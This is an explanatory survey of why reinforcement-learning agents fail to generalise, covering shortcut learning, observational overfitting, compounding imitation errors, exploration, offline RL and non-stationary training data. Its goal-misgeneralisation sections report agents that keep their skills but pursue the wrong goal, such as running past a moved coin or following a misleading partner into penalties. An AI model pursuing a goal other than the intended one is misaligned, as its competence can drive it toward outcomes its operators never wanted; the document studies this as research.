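Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator exposes memorisation, but a network can still pass by relying on an irrelevant feature that accompanies the right answer on every level the generator makes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcuts" for rules like this, which work on test data that resemble the training data but fail once conditions change.

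For example, an image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may not recognise a cow on a beach. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so either shape or location was enough to tell them apart. A fully connected network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

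### Backgrounds and score displays

Agents that learn from the screen take similar shortcuts. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the reward comes from moving right. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect the network's output, highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures, all of which change as the character advances.

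An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. The gain was only about 10 per cent, but the clouds and textures could still mislead the agent.

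Saliency maps do not reliably reveal shortcuts. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, but Blüml and colleagues report that agents judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down with the ball. Altering the game reveals this shortcut, because agents do worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently.

To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues kept the underlying game fixed and varied only what the agent sees:

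$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here s is the true state. The function f produces features that mean the same thing on every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces features that vary with the level θ, such as the scenery. The function h combines both sets of features into one observation. *Observational overfitting* occurs when an agent relies on the features from g_θ.

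The simplest version shows why training on one level cannot settle which features matter. Let the best action be a linear function of the state, a = Ps. The agent sees u = Ws, where W is the same on every level, and v = W_θ s, where W_θ is a random matrix for that level. Both matrices preserve all the information in s, so that WᵀW and W_θᵀW_θ are the identity. Now consider the policy

$$a = \alpha\, P W^{\top} u + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^{\top} v$$

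Since Wᵀu and W_θᵀv both equal s, this policy is perfect on the training level for every value of α. On a new level W_θ is different, and only α = 1 still gives the right action. Song and colleagues proved that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves some dependence on v. Because that version has only one step and an exactly known cost, exploration, bootstrapping and sequential decisions cannot be causing this dependence.

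In the multi-step version, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding more linear layers shrank the gap, even though these layers do not let the policy represent anything new. Other agents saw only the level-specific features, so they could succeed only by memorising. In one such test, a small convolutional network could memorise 30 levels, the IMPALA network only two, and a larger IMPALA network not even two. The extra layers seem to steer training away from memorised solutions, as they do in supervised learning.

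### The moved coin

An agent can also remain highly skilled on altered levels but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, far more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to nearly close the generalisation gap. The coin always stood at the right end of the training levels, as in the original game, but they placed it randomly in the test levels.

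The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its behaviour fits a goal other than the one it was trained for. This differs from rewarding the wrong thing, because the reward was correct throughout.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible, and found that their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one. But two replications found little sign that the coin mattered. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent, a difference that better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain. *Goal Misgeneralization*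 (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a different training algorithm and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not.

Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin much less often even when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and higher percentages reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in new levels.

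Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agents had learned instead. PPO trains a policy and a value function together, and here the value function predicted the highest value beside the end wall, with or without a coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, although both were trained on the same experience. An image classifier has no second output like this that could conflict with its decisions.

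They found the same kind of failure in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Goal is a yellow line | Agent must choose between a red line and a yellow gem | The agent chooses the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and Chests (reward only for opening chests) | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

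Varying the goal's position during training helped less readily in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

An agent that earns little reward in a test may be pursuing the wrong goal, or its policy may be broken. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability under agents that each pursue some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability under policies that are not optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the test is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

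The experimenters tried this calculation on scripted paths in a small grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so in CoinRun they had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward.

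### The case for ordinary underspecification

In the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward. Langosco and colleagues describe this as underspecification, citing D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many different rules fit the training data equally well, and which one a network learns depends on biases built into the network and the training algorithm. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that when a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

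On this view, the CoinRun agent has the same problem as the network that classified stars and moons by location. A network that learned CoinRun by copying an expert would have this problem too, because an expert heading for the coin would make the same moves as one heading for the wall.

Shah and colleagues provide evidence that goal misgeneralisation does not require reinforcement learning. They interpret several known failures of image classifiers as goal misgeneralisation, including a network that learned to detect snow instead of wolves. They also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

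When the training data fit more than one rule, the network's biases determine which one it learns, and these biases are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour over shape, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, or first one kind and then another, and tested them on pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of training could change which objects an agent favoured. Brown and Young connect this with a known effect in neural networks, where features that already work well suppress the learning of others.

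An agent can create a misleading correlation itself, so underspecification does not explain everything. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a T-shaped maze, where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. Once the agent always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location reveals the colour and it no longer has to remember the signal. This correlation exists only because of the agent's policy. If a patch of ice then pushes the agent onto the other path, it can no longer choose the correct goal.

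Suau and colleagues interpret reliance on timers similarly, because a timer indicates progress only if the agent moves through the level in much the same way each time. The Sonic result therefore has a cause that is absent for a classifier on fixed images, although Song and colleagues' one-step problem shows that observational overfitting can also arise without it. Keys and Chests adds another possible cause, which is that the task has intermediate steps. Keys are useful only for opening chests, but an agent can mistake collecting them for the goal, an error that is impossible in a task without such steps.

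### When competence makes the failure worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation deserves separate treatment, even if its origin is familiar, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach far worse states than an incompetent agent would reach by accident. They add that capability and goal are easier to separate in reinforcement learning than in a classifier, because capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to the reward.

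An experiment by Shah and colleagues supports this argument. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another, and scored far below a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing, but its score suffered much less. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

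The moved-coin experiment supports the argument less well, because an agent that runs past the coin gets no more reward than one that gets stuck at the start. Competence led to worse results than random play only where the environment contained penalties that the agent could seek out efficiently.

Systems without reinforcement learning can also do worse than chance. A classifier that relied on location would get every picture wrong if the stars and moons swapped positions. Shah and colleagues describe a simple flight-booking program, with no neural network, that searches for preferences consistent with a traveller's past choices. It infers that the traveller likes expensive night flights, then books the worst flight available. An agent can do more harm than a classifier because its actions can build on one another towards the same wrong end, whereas a classifier's mistakes are separate. This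 is a difficulty for any system that acts over many steps, with or without reinforcement learning, although its cause is often inherited from machine learning in general.

Agents can also behave surprisingly consistently in unfamiliar situations. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right for about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores, although training had never rewarded a consistent ranking.

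*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. A method that improves generalisation in the usual sense could therefore make learning the wrong goal more harmful.

### Remedies from supervised learning and from simulators

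Varied training data is the standard remedy for shortcuts in classifiers, and the randomly placed coins show that it works for agents too. But the designer has to know what to vary, and a few examples in which the shortcut fails may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three maze games to measure how many training levels had to call for different behaviour under the right and wrong goals before agents learned the right one. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, about 10 per cent had to be of this kind in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third.

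They also proved why a small share of revealing levels can fail to teach the right goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α is the share of revealing levels, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal has an average return at most α below the best possible, because it is perfect on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each revealing one. Training that stops at any policy within ε of the best can therefore stop at this one when α ≤ ε.

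Their alternative judges a policy by its worst level. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Training aims to minimise the policy's largest regret across all levels. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle have zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of this optimum falls at most ε short of the best possible return on any level, however rare. In practice, an automated adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret.

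When 1 per cent of levels in the game with cheese in the corner were revealing, every version of this method learned to go for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The strongest version also edited levels and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

That version used an exact solution, which is rarely available. Without one, the adversary estimates regret from the best return the agent has ever achieved on a level. In one variant of Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was small, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. When there were no revealing levels to begin with, the method helped only if its edits could create some.

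Invariance penalties, which train a network to give the same output when irrelevant features change, also come from supervised learning. One example is the loss that DrAC adds for altered screens. Bertoin and Rachelson list others adapted for agents, including a method that compares states by their rewards and transitions, which a set of labelled images would not contain. Langosco and colleagues suggest such penalties might help with goal misgeneralisation but did not test them. None of these penalties can identify the right goal from the original CoinRun levels alone, because the coin and the end wall predict the reward equally well there. Someone has to move the coin or specify that its location is irrelevant.

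Giving the network a list of objects instead of pixels is another way to build in assumptions. In Blüml and colleagues' altered Atari games, one family of object-based agents had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20 per cent. But object-based agents also learned to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong, because the list of objects includes that paddle.

Reinforcement learning has a practical advantage when a simulator is available. The simulator can create a level with the coin in a new place, and the reward function scores the agent's play without anyone labelling the correct moves. To train a classifier on cows at the beach, someone must find or make the pictures and label them. This advantage depends on the reward being correct in unusual levels, an assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues make.

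An agent can also change its behaviour to break a correlation that its behaviour created. In the T-shaped maze, Suau and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the actions with random ones during training, and PPO agents then kept choosing the correct goal when they met the ice. The same kind of noise was not enough in another maze, where the agent had to remember whether it had collected a key.

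## Training on data that the agent's own behaviour produces

A policy's actions help determine which states it faces next. During training, they also help determine what the agent learns from, because the algorithm trains the next policy on the states that the current one visited. A mistake can therefore lead the agent into situations it has not learned to handle, and can also change its training data.

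Imitation learning separates these two effects. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, a network learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action an expert took in each recorded state. The dataset is fixed, and there is no reward, exploration or bootstrapping. But once the network controls a car or a game character, its own actions determine what it sees next.

### How small errors compound

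Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total penalty of a policy π, so lower is better. The expert π* always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, the cloned policy π̂ chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. If ε_t is the probability at step t, the T probabilities add up to εT.

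Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, it is in states that the expert would also have reached. The first disagreement falls on step t with probability at most ε_t. After that the clone may be in states unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. The extra cost is therefore at most

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

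Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the most any policy can lose in 100 steps. A clone that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time therefore has no useful guarantee. If the 100 decisions were separate pictures to classify, the expected number of errors would be 0.01 × 100 = 1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the quadratic growth does occur in some problems. One of their examples, from earlier work on sequence prediction, has no environment. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in the test it has to use its own previous prediction. Their formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes when ε = 0.01 and T = 100.

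The clone's problem is that its training data do not include the states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to supply them:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

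For the resulting guarantee, let ε be the rate of disagreement on the states that the *learned* policy visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement matters only when the two disagree, and then it adds at most u, so over the whole episode

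$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

With u = 1, the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. The size of u depends on the task. It is small if a good driver can quickly correct a car's drift towards the kerb, but it can be close to T if one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, which brings the bound back to 100.

DAgger reaches this bound, up to a constant, if the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, some available policy does well on all the collected states, and the expert can be asked to label them. The comparison of 100 with 1 also assumes the same ε in both cases, although 1 per cent error may be harder to achieve on states that the learner reaches by mistake than on the expert's own.

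### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning's disadvantage relative to interactive methods like DAgger is often much smaller than the quadratic bound suggested.

An average error of 1 per cent can arise in different ways. If the errors are scattered evenly and independently, about 63 per cent of 100-step episodes contain at least one, and each of those episodes may go badly wrong. If the errors are all concentrated in one episode out of a hundred, the clone loses at most 100 in that episode and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most 1. The loss therefore depends on how many episodes contain any departure from the expert, which ε alone does not determine.

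Foster and colleagues bound this probability directly. They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over an episode, these penalties measure how well the clone predicts the expert's entire sequence of actions. Suppose the expert is deterministic and is one of a finite set Π of candidate policies. With n demonstrations, the probability of a departure is then of order log|Π|/n, however long the episodes are. If R is the largest total reward an episode can bring, the expected loss is of order

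$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

When each step can bring a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases. The loss again grows quadratically if the clone uses a separate policy for each time step, because log|Π| then also grows with T. An ordinary neural network avoids this quadratic growth because it applies the same weights at every step.

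They also tested the prediction by cloning expert agents in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider. After they rescaled the rewards to make episodes of different lengths comparable, the gap between clones and experts did not grow with episode length. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

The theory assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues think that the instability engineers have seen in cloned policies is probably real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain it.

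Compounding error is therefore a shared difficulty, which comes from making decisions in sequence. Reinforcement learning has a partial remedy built in, because an agent trains on the states its own policy reaches, as in DAgger, with the reward replacing the expert's answers. But the agent learns little about states its policy avoids.

### States that matter only on new levels

An agent trained and tested on a single level does not need to know what to do in states off the best route once it has found that route. On a new level, it may start somewhere else or make a mistake, and then it does need to know.

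Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this without a neural network. Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of 2 at the goal and −0.04 for every other move. It starts four moves from the goal along one edge in training, and in the corner diagonally opposite the goal in the test. The agent stores its Q-values in a table with one entry for each cell and action, so there is no network to overfit, and visiting one cell gives it no direct information about the others.

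They compared two ways of exploring. One takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise the best-looking one. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus, so the agent keeps returning to them. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both methods quickly found the best route from the starting point used in training. From the new starting point, the UCB agents reliably took the best route, while the agents that explored at random did much worse and their results varied widely.

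Any dataset has gaps, but in reinforcement learning the agent's success creates one. Once the agent has found a good route, it has less and less reason to leave it, so it collects less data about other routes. A later section covers theoretical results on how much exploration a problem requires.

### Exploring what more data can settle

In a game with many levels, the agent cannot simply seek out whatever it is uncertain about, because two levels can look alike for a while and then lead to very different returns. If the agent cannot tell which level it is in, its prediction of the return stays uncertain however often it visits them. Researchers call this uncertainty *aleatoric*, and the kind that more data can reduce *epistemic*.

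Jiang and colleagues designed EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) to pursue only the epistemic kind. The network has M separate output heads, each of which predicts N quantiles of the possible return, from poor outcomes to good ones. If θ_ij is head i's prediction for quantile j, and θ̄_j is the average over the heads, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}(s,a)-\bar\theta_j(s,a)\big)^2$$

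If every head predicts that the return will be 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the outcome is very uncertain, but σ̂_epi is zero because the heads agree. If the heads predict different values for the same quantile, more experience should reduce the uncertainty. EDE adds a multiple of σ̂_epi to the Q-value when it chooses an action. It also runs several copies of the agent in parallel, some exploring more than others, so that the data stay varied after the agent has learned to play well.

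Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on one Procgen game and then ran it on all 16 for the standard 25 million steps. On unseen levels, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method that chooses actions directly from Q-values. Its mean score was close to that of the best policy-based method. Exploring by total uncertainty did significantly worse than exploring by epistemic uncertainty alone. Two other methods that explore by total uncertainty were competitive on Atari but did worse than plain DQN on Procgen.

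In Crafter, a survival game with generated worlds, EDE scored 11.7 per cent after a million steps, while Rainbow, the same agent without the new exploration method, scored 4.3 per cent. But Crafter has a practically unlimited supply of levels and no separate test set, so this result shows faster learning across varied levels rather than a smaller generalisation gap. The Procgen result may not show a smaller gap either, because better exploration can raise the training score, and agents that do better in training usually do better on new levels.

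### Reachable and unreachable levels

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem by comparing agents with nearly the same training scores. They also called a test level *reachable* if some sequence of actions during training could lead to its starting state, and *unreachable* otherwise. Witty and colleagues had similarly distinguished off-policy states from unreachable ones.

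The environment was a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. A DQN agent trained from 40 starting states, which differed in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent. For the reachable test, Weltevrede and colleagues changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable test, they also moved the doorways into an arrangement not used in training.

The experiment varied exploration by reducing the share of random actions to its minimum over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 500,000 steps. The replay buffer, which stores the past experience DQN trains on, could hold all 500,000 steps, so early exploration stayed in the data. Over 100 runs of each version, agents that explored for longer scored about the same in training but acted optimally in a larger share of the reachable states. They also scored higher on the reachable test levels and, less predictably,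 on the unreachable ones.

The result for reachable levels is almost true by definition. An agent that acts optimally in every reachable state must also act optimally on every reachable test level, even if it has memorised each state separately. Memorisation cannot explain the agent's success with a new arrangement of doorways, and the experimenters attribute this success to better internal features in the network.

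In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) offered a more specific explanation. They trained agents on four levels of a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre. Each level had its own background colour and started the agent at the end of a different arm. Along the best routes, each colour always went with the same correct action, so an agent could learn "red means go down" and perform perfectly. But an agent could also move between the ends of the arms, where it would see the same colour in places that required different actions, and the same action would be correct against several colours.

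Recoloured training images are meant to prevent this kind of shortcut, but here the agent can find the counterexamples itself. Explore-Go makes it do so by beginning each episode with a period of pure exploration, which ignores rewards and lasts for a random time up to a fixed maximum. PPO then takes over from wherever the agent has ended up and trains only on what happens afterwards, because it needs experience gathered by its own policy.

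Ordinary PPO failed when the background was a new colour, but PPO with Explore-Go succeeded. New colours are unreachable because no action changes the background. Explore-Go also improved results on unseen Procgen levels. As with the moved coin, a network that copied an expert could learn the same shortcut. However, Explore-Go requires the learner to gather more data, which is impossible when training on a fixed recording.

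### Learning from a recording

*Offline* reinforcement learning allows a more direct test because it trains a policy on a fixed recording of states, actions and rewards, without letting it act. If self-gathered data caused most of the generalisation gap, offline training should remove most of it.

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They recorded a million steps of the finished agents' play on those levels, then trained other networks on the recordings by behavioural cloning and by offline reinforcement learning. One of the offline methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers its value estimates to avoid overrating actions. The table shows average returns in five of the 16 games.

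| Game | Recorded PPO play | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | CQL, training levels | CQL, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.64 | 9.48 | 8.26 | 8.58 | 7.22 |
| Maze | 9.22 | 9.00 | 4.46 | 7.34 | 3.04 |
| Miner | 12.46 | 12.36 | 7.85 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Heist | 7.97 | 7.78 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 0.44 |
| StarPilot | 27.69 | 20.91 | 17.69 | 26.36 | 22.42 |

In Maze, the clone almost matched the recorded agent on the training levels, but its score halved on new ones. It was trained without rewards, exploration or bootstrapping, so a large gap between training and new levels can arise without them. Some of the loss may still come from compounding errors, because one wrong turn in a new maze can lead the clone into positions that the recorded agent never visited.

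Cloning scored highest on new levels in 12 of the 16 games, ahead of three offline reinforcement learning methods and two transformer-based methods. The offline reinforcement learning methods scored highest in the other four, including StarPilot. Adding a weaker agent's play to the recordings did not change the overall ranking, although learning from rewards should help most when some of the recorded play is poor. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with this mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games, so its disadvantage appeared when it had to learn many levels at once.

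Ordinary PPO, which gathered its own data, had a higher average score on new levels than any method that learned from the recordings. However, PPO had 25 million steps of experience and the others had only one million. To test whether the amount of data mattered, the experimenters increased the recordings to ten million steps from the same 200 levels. Scores rose slightly and the generalisation gap barely changed.

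The variety of levels made much more difference. When the recordings still totalled a million steps but covered as many as 100,000 levels, every method did substantially better on new levels, while training scores stayed about the same. The recorded agents had also trained on the larger set of levels, so some of the improvement may come from better play in the recordings. Even so, the result resembles those of the CoinRun and Procgen experiments on the number of training levels, and here it also holds for purely supervised learning.

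Mediratta and colleagues think that PPO generalises better because it meets a wider range of states while it learns. But when they trained the offline methods on samples from the full history of PPO's training, the resulting policies did badly even on the training levels. Much of that history is poor play, which a clone will copy. Access to the same varied experience was therefore not enough to reproduce what PPO had learned from it. (The next section considers the effect of learning from such data as they change.)

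### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning, unlike cloning, estimates the values of actions that may never appear in the recording, and it cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. Many methods therefore use *pessimism*, deliberately underestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. Mediratta and colleagues suspect that this pessimism explains why these methods perform worse than cloning on new levels, where almost everything is unfamiliar. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) also attributes much of the difficulty to states outside the training data, and reports that recordings of mediocre play can help if they cover more of the environment.

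In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (July 2026) argue that the cause is pessimism that does not respect the symmetries of the task, rather than too much pessimism. In their example, a simulated two-jointed arm must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle in training and can be anywhere on it in the test. Rotating the whole scene does not change the correct movement, so it should not change the values either.

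Two theorems apply to an infinitely wide network that learns to copy a given set of pessimistic values. If the values are the same for all rotated versions of a state, and the best action stands out by a large enough margin, the network can generalise perfectly with high probability, however pessimistic the values are. If the values differ between rotated versions, even mild pessimism guarantees failure on new levels in some problems, although the policy was perfect in training.

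Ordinary networks behaved similarly. The table gives average returns at new shoulder positions, where the maximum is about 1.

| Largest underestimate of a value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The last asymmetric result exaggerates the effect on generalisation, because that network scored only 0.51 even at its training positions. But the symmetric results are clear evidence that a lot of pessimism can be harmless.

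In real offline learning, the pattern of pessimism depends on which actions were recorded in which states, so an uneven recording produces uneven pessimism. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried to restore the symmetry with data augmentation. They recorded play of varying quality from a single shoulder position and trained an offline method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), on this data together with copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

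| Recorded play | No augmentation | Training on rotated copies | Penalty for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The method in the last column uses the same kind of penalty as DrAC, and it helped most when the recorded play was not expert. So the weakness comes from how offline reinforcement learning estimates values, but an effective remedy is similar to one from supervised learning. However, the method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and the evidence comes from one simple task and two algorithms. Nobody has shown that uneven pessimism limited offline methods on Procgen.

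### Putting the loop back

Another way to use a recording is to build a simulator from it and let the agent act there. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a *world model*, a network that predicts the next screen from recent screens and actions. They used a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games. A second network predicted rewards and when episodes would end. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning entirely in this simulator, then tested it on unseen levels of the real games.

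They also compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning on recordings that mixed expert, mediocre and random play. Cloning beat CQL, IQL and a third offline method in all seven games, which agrees with the earlier comparison. The full world-model method, IMAC, beat cloning in all seven. In three of them the returns on unseen levels were:

| Game | Cloning | World model, random starting points | World model, selected starting points (IMAC) |
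|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

In the middle column, the agent again learns from data that its own actions produce, but it starts from recorded states chosen at random and continues for a random number of steps. Its scores were close to those of cloning in most games. IMAC keeps a list of starting points and returns more often to those where outcomes were better than the agent had predicted, which suggests that it still has something to learn there. With only three runs per game, the small differences between the first two columns are uncertain, but selecting the starting points clearly improved scores in every game.

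## Training data that change as the agent learns

An agent's training data change whenever its policy does, even if the environment stays exactly the same. Researchers call such data *non-stationary*. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three sources of change, all of which occur in the maze game:

- **The states visited.** An untrained policy moves at random and mostly sees cells near the start. As it improves, it reaches cells further away.
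- **The true value of the current policy.** Ten moves from the goal, a random policy can expect a low return and a good one about 0.9. The correct value for that cell therefore rises during training, although the maze is the same.
- **The targets used to estimate that value.** With bootstrapping, the target for a cell two moves from the goal is γ times the network's prediction for the cell next to the goal. It starts near zero and approaches 0.99 only as the network learns the neighbouring value. This would happen even if the policy never changed.

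Much of this change is temporary, because the data settle once the policy does. Igl and colleagues tested whether a network then overwrites what it learned from its early data. They used an image classifier instead of an agent, because changing an agent's data also changes how it explores.

### An image classifier with a disturbed start

They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. Every network spent the last 1,500 epochs on the full, correct dataset, but for the first 1,000 the experimenters altered the training data in one of three ways.

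In the first version, the network started with a small fraction of the images and received more after each epoch, much as an agent meets a growing range of states. In the second, every image started with a wrong label, and the experimenters corrected a fixed number of labels after each epoch. In the third, they also redrew the incorrect labels at random every epoch. These label errors loosely imitate the steady and fluctuating errors of a value function that is still learning.

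| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Incorrect labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Incorrect labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18 | 23.4 |

All four networks fit the training data almost perfectly, but the disturbed ones made between 14 and 58 per cent more mistakes on new images. The growing dataset caused the largest increase, even though it never contained a wrong label. Training for a further 1,500 epochs on the full dataset did not undo this.

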